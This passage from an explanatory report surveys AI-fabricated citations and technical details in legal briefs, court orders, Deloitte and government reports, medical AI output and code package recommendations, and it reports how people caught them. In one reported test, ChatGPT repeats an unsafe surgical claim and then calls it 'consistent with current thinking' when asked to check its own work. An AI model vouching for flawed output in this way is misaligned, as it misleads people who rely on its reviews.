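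Wilner emailed the lawyers about two authorities that he couldn't confirm. They removed those two and sent back a new version the same day, apparently without checking the rest, which still contained about six AI errors. Wilner refused to consider the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), Judge Laurie Miller in Minneapolis found that the defendant's lawyer had cited invented cases to support a motion to move the dispute from court to arbitration. The opposing lawyer admitted that he hadn't reviewed the cases before arguing against the motion. *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces Miller's explanation. After the hearing, she looked up the key cases to see whether the lawyers had read them correctly, and could not find some of them. She noted that software could have checked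 the whole list, but she had not used any.

### Citations for rules that everyone knows

Lawyers also cite cases for points that nobody disputes, and fabricated citations for such points have got past opponents more easily. In *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), a woman who had tripped on a loose brick in a sidewalk sued the city and the owner of the neighbouring property, lost, and appealed. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the appeals judges found while preparing for the hearing that her lawyer's brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented the law in ten others. Neither opposing lawyer had mentioned any of this.

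The judges asked both lawyers why. The property owner's lawyer said he hadn't noticed that the principle of law in the brief was incorrect. He promised to check every case in future, even those cited for "general principles of law", such as the principle that courts should read certain laws generously. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but had concentrated on the one issue that affected the city, whether it had received written notice of the defect.

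The city's lawyer seems not to have examined the citations. The property owner's lawyer says he read the legal statement, found nothing wrong with it, and so saw no reason to look at the case cited for it. A lawyer can know a general rule without remembering which cases courts cite for it, so an unfamiliar case name after a familiar rule would not seem odd.

Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson did not accept the lawyer's explanation. She said that any appellate lawyer doing the work "would have to notice that something in the wording" was wrong. Her colleague Hector LaSalle pointed out that the brief relied on a nonexistent standard attributed to New York's highest court. An invented standard is not a general principle, so the lawyer's explanation probably covers some of the thirteen bad citations but not all.

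In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), the lawyer for an immigrant who had been refused a visa waiver cited two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation in a brief to the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. They appeared in the most routine part of the brief, the section on the standard of review, which is the rule for how closely the court will re-examine the earlier decision. Nearly every appeal has such a section, and lawyers tend to reuse the wording. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had "presumably copied and pasted" the passage from another brief, which she couldn't find again. *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, by Hoffee and Berman, quotes the court's decision.

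If she was right, she and the government's lawyers missed the fabrications, and readers of the earlier brief probably did too. Researchers have long passed on misprinted references in the same way. But nobody can confirm her account without the earlier brief.

Two months later the same court decided *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026). Roughly half of the cases cited in one brief either did not exist or were wrongly identified as Seventh Circuit decisions. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. With about half the citations false, a person who looked up five at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.5⁵). So however convincing the citations looked, the government's lawyers either looked up very few of them or found the problem and kept quiet.

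### Invented cases on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), both sides filed invented cases, and neither reported the other's. Tom Withers, a lawyer, had sued the Mississippi city over his fees. The *Sanctions Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists six nonexistent cases, four from the city's lawyers and two from Withers's. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered them when she couldn't find the cases cited in the briefs. All four lawyers said they first learned of the problem from her.

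The names suited the court, since *Riley v. City of Tupelo* and *Harris v. City of Grenada* sound like ordinary disputes with Mississippi towns. The docket number given for *Buckner v. Walker* contained the letters "SA", which are Aycock's initials and also appear in the number of the Withers case, so it looked like one of her own decisions. Typical details like this can backfire, because Aycock was the person best placed to know that the citation was false.

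None of the lawyers had checked the citations, so the details had not fooled them. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used an AI tool and filed the result without verifying it. Each filing also had a local colleague's electronic signature, and both local lawyers admitted that they hadn't reviewed it. In June 2026 Aycock removed all four from the case and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026).

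### Invented material in judges' orders

Judges have accepted some fabrications too. In a California case, Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of their dog. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the request. Torres Campos's lawyer replied without questioning them, and later cited them as real in a draft order, which the trial court adopted.

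Torres Campos then appealed, partly because the order relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but refused to help him, since his own side had written the order. Two lawyers and a court had handled the citations by then, and apparently none had looked the cases up. Torres Campos's lawyer had a particularly strong reason to check, because the cases supported the other side.

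In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and the wife pointed out the fakes on appeal. Judges often ask a lawyer for a draft order to save time. If they sign it without looking up the cases, any invented case in it becomes part of the court's decision.

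Judges' own staff have also introduced false material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. In letters that Grassley released in October 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both judges said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review, which would mean that no reviewer had missed the errors.

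Known cases in which a judge was responsible for the false material are rare. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted four such US cases in 2025 and four in the first seven months of 2026. But a judge's error may be less likely to come to light, since only the losing side and a higher court have a strong reason to look for it.

### Why lawyers did not check

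Apart from Schwartz, these lawyers generally said they hadn't checked the citations, mostly for reasons involving AI, colleagues or time. Hardly any said a citation had fooled them.

Some said they didn't know that AI could invent a case. This was believable in early 2023, but judges have largely stopped accepting it. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted the invented citations on Withers's side, told Aycock at a hearing in January 2026 that she hadn't known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. That March, Wilson filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she hadn't verified them. Ignorance can't explain the second failure, because by then she knew that AI could invent cases.

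Others had trusted a colleague. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, K&L Gates on Ellis George, and the local lawyers in Mississippi on their co-counsel. In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), a Utah case listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an unlicensed law clerk put ChatGPT's citations into a petition, and neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed it before filing. The other side showed that one of the cited cases, *Royer v. Nelson*, existed only in ChatGPT's output. Several people handled the document in each of these cases, but this added no protection because each relied on someone else's work.

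Lawyers also blamed a lack of time or of access to legal databases. The lawyer in *Dec* said that immigration enforcement in Chicago had greatly increased her firm's caseload. Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its cheaper service gave limited access to federal cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, illness and caring for relatives, which were all problems before AI.

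The 90% figure doesn't prove that small firms are more careless. As Pfefferkorn notes, small firms and solo lawyers dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for most cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to file a fake. Large firms may also have staff who catch fabrications before anyone files them, but K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers, did not catch those in *Lacey*.

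### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar who teaches at HEC Paris, maintains the main public database of these cases. It listed 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he did not think this was a large number.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 cases worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

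These shares don't show which group is more careful, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. Liu and colleagues point out that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. These litigants aren't experts, so we can learn little about trained readers from a fake that convinces them. The trained readers in their cases are the opposing lawyer and the judge.

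Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 cases listed in October 2026, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Checking only that the authority exists will not catch this error.

The database is a limited guide to how often fabrications succeed, because Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits fakes that every reader believed or skipped, as well as those that an opponent spotted and the lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Other lists use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by a British barrister, includes suspected as well as confirmed cases in its total of 100.

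The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. But he finds some decisions long after courts issue them. Bloomberg Government reported about 712 entries in his database at the end of December 2025, while Demir's October 2026 figures imply 939 cases from before 2026 (2,203 − 1,264), so Charlotin had added more than 200 older cases. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too, and the real fall may be smaller than it looks.

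### Must a lawyer check the other side's citations?

Several courts now expect lawyers to find their opponents' fabrications as well as their own. Miller wrote in *Nuvola* that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases their opponents cite. Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi have made similar statements. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit criticised the government's lawyers for missing the fakes, though less severely than it criticised the lawyer who filed them.

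These courts criticised the opposing lawyers but did not fine them. A lawyer who misses an opponent's fabricated citations can still lose money, though. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because the other side had not alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the fakes only from the court.

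Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it would be a slippery slope to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate for missing an opponent's fake citations. The rules on honesty in court apply to what a lawyer signs or says, and these lawyers neither signed the fakes nor repeated them. Hoffee and Berman also doubt that the federal rules allow sanctions against a lawyer who only failed to uncover someone else's fake. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, replied that representing a client properly already means reading the cases that the other side relies on, and a lawyer who did so would notice if they didn't exist.

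The Volokh Conspiracy objects to the cost of checking citations, since many support side points that nobody disputes and the client pays for the time. Software can find possible errors quickly, but a lawyer still has to examine each one, rule out a typo, and write it up for the court. At five minutes per lookup, the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief would take two and a quarter hours, and lawyers on both sides would have to do this for every brief. Clients sometimes get the money back when the citations turn out to be fake, but nobody reimburses them for checking a clean brief. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

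The cost objection is much weaker for citations that an opponent's argument depends on. A lawyer has to read those cases anyway to answer the argument, and they are the most likely to mislead a judge. A duty to check only those citations would have exposed the fakes in *Nuvola* before the hearing, and those in the dog custody case before they reached the court's order.

A check by the opponent would probably not have caught the routine citations in *Dec*. Such citations do less damage in the case itself, because the rule they support is often correct. In *Lacey*, Wilner said the invented authorities were close to the real law, though he called this a weak defence. But other lawyers can copy a routine citation into later briefs, as the lawyer in *Dec* thought she had done. The filing lawyer is in the best position to stop this, because one check before filing protects everyone who later reads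 the brief. The opponent's check is still useful, because in most of these cases the filing lawyer had not checked the brief at all.

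## Government and consultancy reports with invented sources

Journalists and researchers have found invented sources in several government-commissioned reports. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent and the judge both have a reason to look it up. A commissioned report usually has no opponent, and the officials who receive it may care more about its recommendations than its footnotes. In the best-documented example, the Australian government has released emails and letters that record some of the checks people made before publication.

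### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) uses an IT system to penalise people on welfare automatically, for example by pausing their payments. In December 2024 DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review whether the system followed the law and the department's policy. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it that month, according to the Associated Press (2025).

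Three days before delivery, an assistant director at the department sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, according to emails that DEWR later released. The list covered eleven footnotes with broken links and three pages with missing or misplaced page numbers. This check could not have exposed the invented works, because they had no links. The official was not looking for invented works, and neither are peer reviewers when they scan a reference list for missing papers.

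In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September 2025, Deloitte said its team had used two AI tools, ChatGPT and the firm's own MyAssist, just before issuing the report, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". For the citations, staff gave the tool the full source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow a style guide. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte did not say in either letter whether anyone had compared the references with the works themselves.

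Probably nobody read all the footnotes closely. Footnote 133 ends with the department's web domain repeated three times, each time followed by "+2", and footnote 121 ends in a similar way. ChatGPT adds labels like these to its answers when it searches the web, so somebody probably copied the text from there. A reader could have seen that something was wrong without knowing any welfare law.

### How Chris Rudge noticed

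Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, was messaging a friend about the report when he noticed an odd reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*. The subtitle described it as a study of Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits. In *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors*, Karp (2025) quotes Rudge calling it "such a specific and unlikely publication" and saying he would have studied the book if it existed. Crawford is a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university, and the title also seemed to Rudge to be outside her field.

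The false reference combines real and invented details. Crawford published *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* with Federation Press in 2017, and the false entry has the correct author and publisher and a title that starts with the same words. Someone who knew only her name and general subject could easily have accepted it. But Rudge knew the literature on welfare law well enough that he expected to have heard of a whole book about Centrelink.

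Rudge's accounts differ on how certain he was. He told the Associated Press that he "instantaneously knew" the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". But *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) reports that he checked the references twice and asked colleagues whether they had written the works before concluding that AI was responsible. The second account seems more realistic, since people often remember being more certain of a correct suspicion than they were. In either case, he knew the field well enough to know where to look, and he or others then confirmed the suspicion by asking the supposed authors.

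Rudge took his concerns to the Australian Financial Review, which contacted Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the report was finished. DEWR received a similar query that day. It listed four works:

- two books by Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed
- an article by Carolyn Adams on social security, which also seemed not to exist
- an article by Terry Carney, which was real but had a different title

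All four were legal scholarship close to Rudge's own field. When DEWR's staff later looked up the references one by one, they also could not find a paper attributed to Björn Regnell, a professor in Sweden, on planning software releases. A welfare lawyer would have no reason to know what Regnell had written. An expert who recognises a colleague's supposed work can discover that a list has a problem, but someone still has to look up the entries from other fields.

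Rudge also found that the report misquoted a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, about the government's "robo-debt" scheme of automated welfare debts. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) describes the errors. Deloitte's report quoted "Justice Davis" (the judge's name is Davies) from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a document that has no such paragraphs. It also gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case. And it treated *Amato* as decided by the judge, although the case ended in consent orders, which record what the two sides agreed. A specialist in robo-debt might remember how the case ended, but anyone could have found the false quotation by opening the document. Deloitte's team had asked an AI tool to shorten the summary of *Amato*.

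### Three false references or fifty-nine

The published counts vary widely because they measure different things. In October the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025) mentioned three nonexistent academic references, probably the two books by Crawford and the article by Adams. Rudge told the Associated Press that he had found up to 20 errors, including the misquoted case.

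Shmatko, Esau and Cui (2025) give a third count in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, listing 20 of the Deloitte report's 141 footnotes as probable fabrications. They work for GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, so they have an interest in finding errors, but they had a person check the results.

| Count | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Australian Financial Review | Academic works that do not exist |
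| Up to 20 | Rudge | Errors of any kind |
| 20 | Shmatko and colleagues | Footnotes citing works they could not find |
| 59 | DEWR | Entries marked for review in the final report and a companion document |

Six of the 20 footnotes cite the same invented book by Crawford, and three cite the same speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", whose name combines those of a judge, Melissa Perry, and an academic, Natalie Cujes. The 20 footnotes therefore cite only 13 different works. DEWR's staff traced one of these to a real accounting article with a different title and slightly different author names, so the best single estimate for the final report is probably about a dozen invented works.

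DEWR's total is much higher because many of the entries it flagged had only small faults, such as a misspelt name or the wrong date for a newspaper article. But its staff also passed incorrect references. The report cites an article by Rik van Berkel on welfare in the Netherlands twice, three footnotes apart, first as a chapter in a 2017 book and then as a journal article. DEWR marked both as accurate. According to Shmatko and colleagues, van Berkel wrote the article in 2006, and it did not appear in that book. DEWR's staff seem to have checked only that a work with that title existed.

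The GPTZero software mistakenly accepted the false title of Carney's article because it found the title online, in an Australian government document analysing Deloitte's citations. Publishing a list to expose false references can therefore make them look real to people or programs that later search for them.

### The corrected report and the refund

Deloitte at first told the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". This was a fair description of the reference to Carney's article, which had the right journal, volume and year, but it is harder to believe about the others. Deloitte replaced all six citations of Crawford's invented book with a single chapter she wrote with two colleagues. The original footnotes had cited pages from 45 to 125, a range far longer than a normal chapter. Deloitte also replaced Adams's invented article on social security with her real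 article about the office of Australia's information commissioner, from a different journal and year.

Janina Boughey, a law professor who co-wrote two of the replacement works, told the Australian Financial Review that they didn't support one of the report's citations and might support two others only in a general way. Crawford agreed. If a replacement doesn't support the sentence that cites it, the correction replaces a fabricated reference with a misrepresented one, which is harder to catch.

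Deloitte finished a corrected version on 26 September, and DEWR published it a week later. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, the department said that people had prepared the new citations without AI. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors in the corrected version and quoted two academics who questioned whether their work was relevant to the report. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025).

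In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI, which Rudge called a confession. But in its letters, Deloitte described the disclosed tool as one that DEWR had approved for analysing computer code. Staff had used other tools on the citations. On 8 September, in correspondence it has also released, the department complained that Deloitte had never told it AI had caused the errors. It asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte has since done so.

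### Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report by Deloitte on its health workforce. The report had cost nearly C$1.6 million and advised the province, which was short of nurses and doctors, on matters such as virtual care and payments to keep staff. Six months later the Independent, a local news outlet, revealed that some of the cited papers did not exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) summarises the investigation.

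The reporters contacted researchers whom the report named as authors. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor in Nova Scotia, told them that the paper attributed to her did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Other researchers said they had never worked with their supposed co-authors. An outsider would believe such a list because it names real people in related fields, but those people know at once that it's wrong. Another paper supposedly came from the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but a search of the journal's database did not find it.

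Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report. It promised to correct the citations and stood by the recommendations.

Reporters had used the same method on the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, published in May 2025. They checked its references and contacted the authors named in them. Shmatko and colleagues also ran their software on that report.

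### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026. The Cabinet had approved it on 25 March and 1 April (African News Agency, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, 2026). At least 10% of the academic references in the draft's reference list were fictitious (DLA Piper, *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy*, 2026).

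The news site News24 reported on 25 April that the policy cited "completely fictitious" academic journals and that experts believed the references were AI hallucinations (ITWeb, 2026). The department investigated and confirmed the problem. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy the next day, 16 days after its publication. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them properly.

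Ministers approving a policy have little reason to read its reference list, and there is no public record that any did, so their approval is weak evidence that the references were convincing.

### Specialists and journalists

The people who exposed these reports mostly combined knowledge of a field with searching, but they started in different places:

| Report | Public for | Who raised the alarm | How they confirmed it |
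|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | Up to seven weeks | A welfare law researcher | Asked the supposed authors and searched for the works |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health report | About six months | Reporters | Asked the supposed authors and searched a journal's database |
| South African AI policy | 15 days | Reporters | Consulted experts, and the department then investigated |

The Australian case is the only one in which a specialist clearly noticed the invented references first. The accounts of the other two cases don't explain what first made the reporters suspicious. The reporters may already have known that such reports could contain invented references, since the Canadian investigation appeared about a month after news of Deloitte's refund in Australia.

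Asking the named authors works well because they know what they have written. A database may be missing a real paper, but if Crawford says she did not write a book, there is little doubt that the citation is wrong. This method requires an author who is alive, willing to answer and easy to contact. It also takes longer than a search, so it makes sense to email authors only about works that a search doesn't find.

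Deloitte could easily have done these checks. At five minutes each, looking up all 141 footnotes in the Australian report would have taken about 12 hours. A report's writers can also check its sources more easily than its readers can, since the writers should already have them.

These cases probably make readers seem quicker to notice fabrications than they are, because they include only the ones somebody caught. Nobody knows how many welfare specialists saw the reference to Crawford's book before Rudge did and did not question it. In a field with few active researchers, a report's invented sources could go unnoticed for years.

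### Can the conclusions stand without the sources?

Deloitte maintained that its corrections "in no way impact or affect" the Australian report's findings and recommendations, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). DEWR agreed. This is a reasonable defence of some of the findings. Deloitte reported poor documentation and undetected defects in the IT system, and it based its review on the system's code, interviews and DEWR's documents. Whether the code has defects doesn't depend on whether Crawford wrote a book about Centrelink. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful.

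But a source that can be removed without changing a conclusion was not supporting it. Rudge described the works attributed to his colleagues as "tokens of legitimacy" that Deloitte had cited without reading. The defence is strongest if he is right, but that would mean Deloitte cited works it had not relied on. The defence is weaker for the misquoted legal case, because DEWR had commissioned the report partly to learn whether the department was following the law.

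The false references also affect how far readers can trust the rest of the report. Readers can't examine Deloitte's interviews or its analysis of the code, so they have to rely on the firm's care. The footnotes were one of the few parts that outsiders could check, and about one in seven cited a work that Shmatko and colleagues couldn't find. This is a good reason for someone independent to repeat part of the code analysis, but it doesn't prove the analysis was wrong, since the citation errors came from different tools at the end of the project. The false citations alone don't support Rudge's stronger claim that nobody can trust the recommendations because AI did the core analysis.

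The defence is much weaker in Newfoundland and Labrador, where the report used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If the paper cited as evidence that a measure is worth its cost doesn't exist, the conclusion is unsupported, even if it is true.

Malatsi rejected this kind of defence for the South African policy. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the draft's credibility, as reported in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). But withdrawing a draft during public consultation is easier than discarding a finished review. For a finished report, it would be more useful to check what other evidence supports each statement that cited an invented work. Replacing the reference with a real work on a similar subject, as Deloitte did in Australia, skips that check.

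## Invented technical details in medicine and software

Besides references, language models invent technical details, such as the name of a brain structure, a laboratory method or a software function. References are easy to pick out for checking because they have a fixed format and each describes a work that an index should contain. An invented detail looks like any other part of the sentence, so readers won't think to check it unless they already suspect it.

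It is harder to know where to check a medical or chemical term than a name in software. Public registries list every software package (a bundle of ready-made code) that programmers can install from them, and a program's source code contains all of its own functions. But nobody keeps a list of every term that a doctor or chemist might correctly use. Specialists abbreviate terms, vary them and coin new ones, so a term that isn't in a textbook may still be right. Even when a search finds the term in print, the source may be mistaken.

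### "Basilar ganglia"

In May 2024 Google presented Med-Gemini, a family of AI models that interpret medical images and other health data. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a report that one of these models generated from a head CT scan. The report mentions an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood). No part of the brain is called the "basilar ganglia", but the brain does have basal ganglia, which are deep structures that help to control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

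Neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the word and told Google, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). The paper lists 47 authors, five of them for clinical work, although The Verge puts the total at more than 50. Yang and colleagues also thank two other people for reviewing the examples.

*Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), Google's announcement, shows the phrase in green, the colour for a correct finding that the original radiologist had missed. Someone at Google must have read the phrase to choose it for highlighting, so the error got through because it was convincing. The scan may have made it more convincing. Google says that the damage was real, and a reviewer who compared the report with the image would have found an old infarct about where the report put it.

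Reviewers of other examples did comment on wording. One objected to "the most common cause" in a description of a skin lesion, and another pointed out that a chest X-ray report described the depth of the patient's chest, which usually requires a side view. In a second oddity that the caption doesn't mention, the head scan report describes an old infarct and right afterward states that no "infarction" is seen. This may refer only to recent infarction, but the report doesn't specify that, and the paper labels the example a "correct abnormal case".

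Google first changed "basilar" to "basal" in its announcement without saying so, and employees told Moore it was a typo. After Moore complained publicly, Google restored the original word and said in a caption that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning was unchanged. The paper still contained the phrase, uncorrected, when The Verge published its article.

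The explanation is plausible because the model learned from radiology reports, which doctors often dictate, and a transcriber could easily mistake one word for the other. If that happened, the model copied an existing error rather than making up a body part. Google could settle this by counting how often the phrase occurs in those reports. Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo.

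Google is probably right that a radiologist would understand the phrase, because "ganglia" rules out the artery. A less specialised reader might not, and doctors treat strokes in the ganglia and the artery very differently. Maulin Shah, an information officer at a large American hospital group, told The Verge that the two-letter difference is "a big deal".

Other errors were easier to find because the scan contradicted them, which it doesn't do when a report gives a real finding a false name. Yang and colleagues had a radiologist compare 92 of the model's head and neck reports with the originals. Some of the model's reports would have led to the wrong care when the originals would not. In those reports, roughly half of the errors were missed findings, and the other half were hallucinations, such as cysts or bleeding that the scan did not show.

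### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Several published papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy," a method that does not exist. The name resembles scanning electron microscopy, a standard way to make images of very small objects. A Russian chemist spotted the phrase in a 2022 paper that the journal has since retracted, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*.

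Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the chemist, who uses a pseudonym, then posted a comment in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more papers with the phrase, most of which had authors from Iran.

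Two separate accidents seem to have produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Magazinov found a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. ZME Science reports that the phrase turned up again in papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A mistranslation is a better explanation for the phrase's use by Iranian authors than an obscure scanned article.

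Magazinov suspected that language models had learned the phrase from the scanned text and reproduced it in new papers. That could explain why the phrase keeps appearing, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular paper, because an author could have mistranslated the term or copied it from someone else. Researchers have called the phrase a "digital fossil", and the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, thinks models very likely contain other quirks of this kind.

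Searching for the phrase works badly as a check because it turns up published papers that use it, and every new paper makes the phrase look better established. Journals could block the phrase automatically, but the ADM+S Centre points out that this would also block articles about the mistake.

No record shows whether the papers' reviewers noticed the phrase. Freethink says that most scientists would respond to it with a blank stare, which suggests that the reviewers skimmed past it. But people often miss a wrong word in a familiar expression, so the reviewers may have read the phrase and seen "scanning". Elsevier knew about the phrase, because it defended it when people questioned it and issued a correction only later. But publishers have their own reasons to avoid corrections, so this is weak evidence that the phrase convinced anyone there.

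### Sound references and unsafe advice

An article can also contain a dangerous error even when all its terms and references are real. Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, gave ChatGPT-5 six bullet points about placenta percreta, the most severe form of a condition in which the placenta does not separate normally from the uterus. They asked it to write a short article with references, then to confirm that the content was sound.

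The last bullet point was a trap. It started from a real debate, in which some researchers now think the condition comes from an abnormal uterus rather than an invasive placenta, and drew the unsafe conclusion that well-prepared secondary-level hospitals, which are not specialist centres, may now manage such cases. ChatGPT's article repeated the conclusion. When asked to check its work, ChatGPT noted that the article didn't mean just any hospital, but wrote that the claim was "consistent with current thinking". Matsubara and colleagues say that only specialist centres should do this surgery and that the results elsewhere could be devastating. All nine references were appropriate.

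The paper's abstract describes the inputs as medically correct, but the last bullet point isn't. The prompt also told ChatGPT to conclude that the surgery had become safer. So the model did not invent the dangerous claim. Matsubara and colleagues acknowledge this and call it "premise amplification", meaning that the model extended a flawed premise without properly challenging it. The article also said that the new theory had already influenced surgery, and it overstated the benefit of blocking an artery with a balloon. These two smaller errors are better evidence that the model makes its own mistakes, although the prompt nudged it towards both.

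In a second test, on high cholesterol, the model left out familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form that affects about one person in 300 to 500 and needs early, intensive treatment. The article instead said that high cholesterol requires "patience rather than urgency".

The test covered only two articles, and the doctors who designed it also judged the results. They did not compare the articles with what an inexperienced human author would write from the same notes. Still, a reader who looked up all nine references would have found nothing wrong, and might have trusted the surgical advice more as a result.

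### Package names that do not exist

Programmers install packages by typing a command with the package's name, mostly from the registries PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code, collected the package names from any install commands, and asked each model which packages its code and the task would need. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not in the registry, including 205,474 different invented names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones.

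Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Invented references usually change from run to run, perhaps because a reference has many more parts to vary than a name of one or two words.

Most of the invented package names were not misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% needed one or two changes, and 48.6% needed six or more. A name spelled very differently from any real one can still look normal, because package names often describe what the package does, and a model can easily join two suitable words that nobody has joined before.

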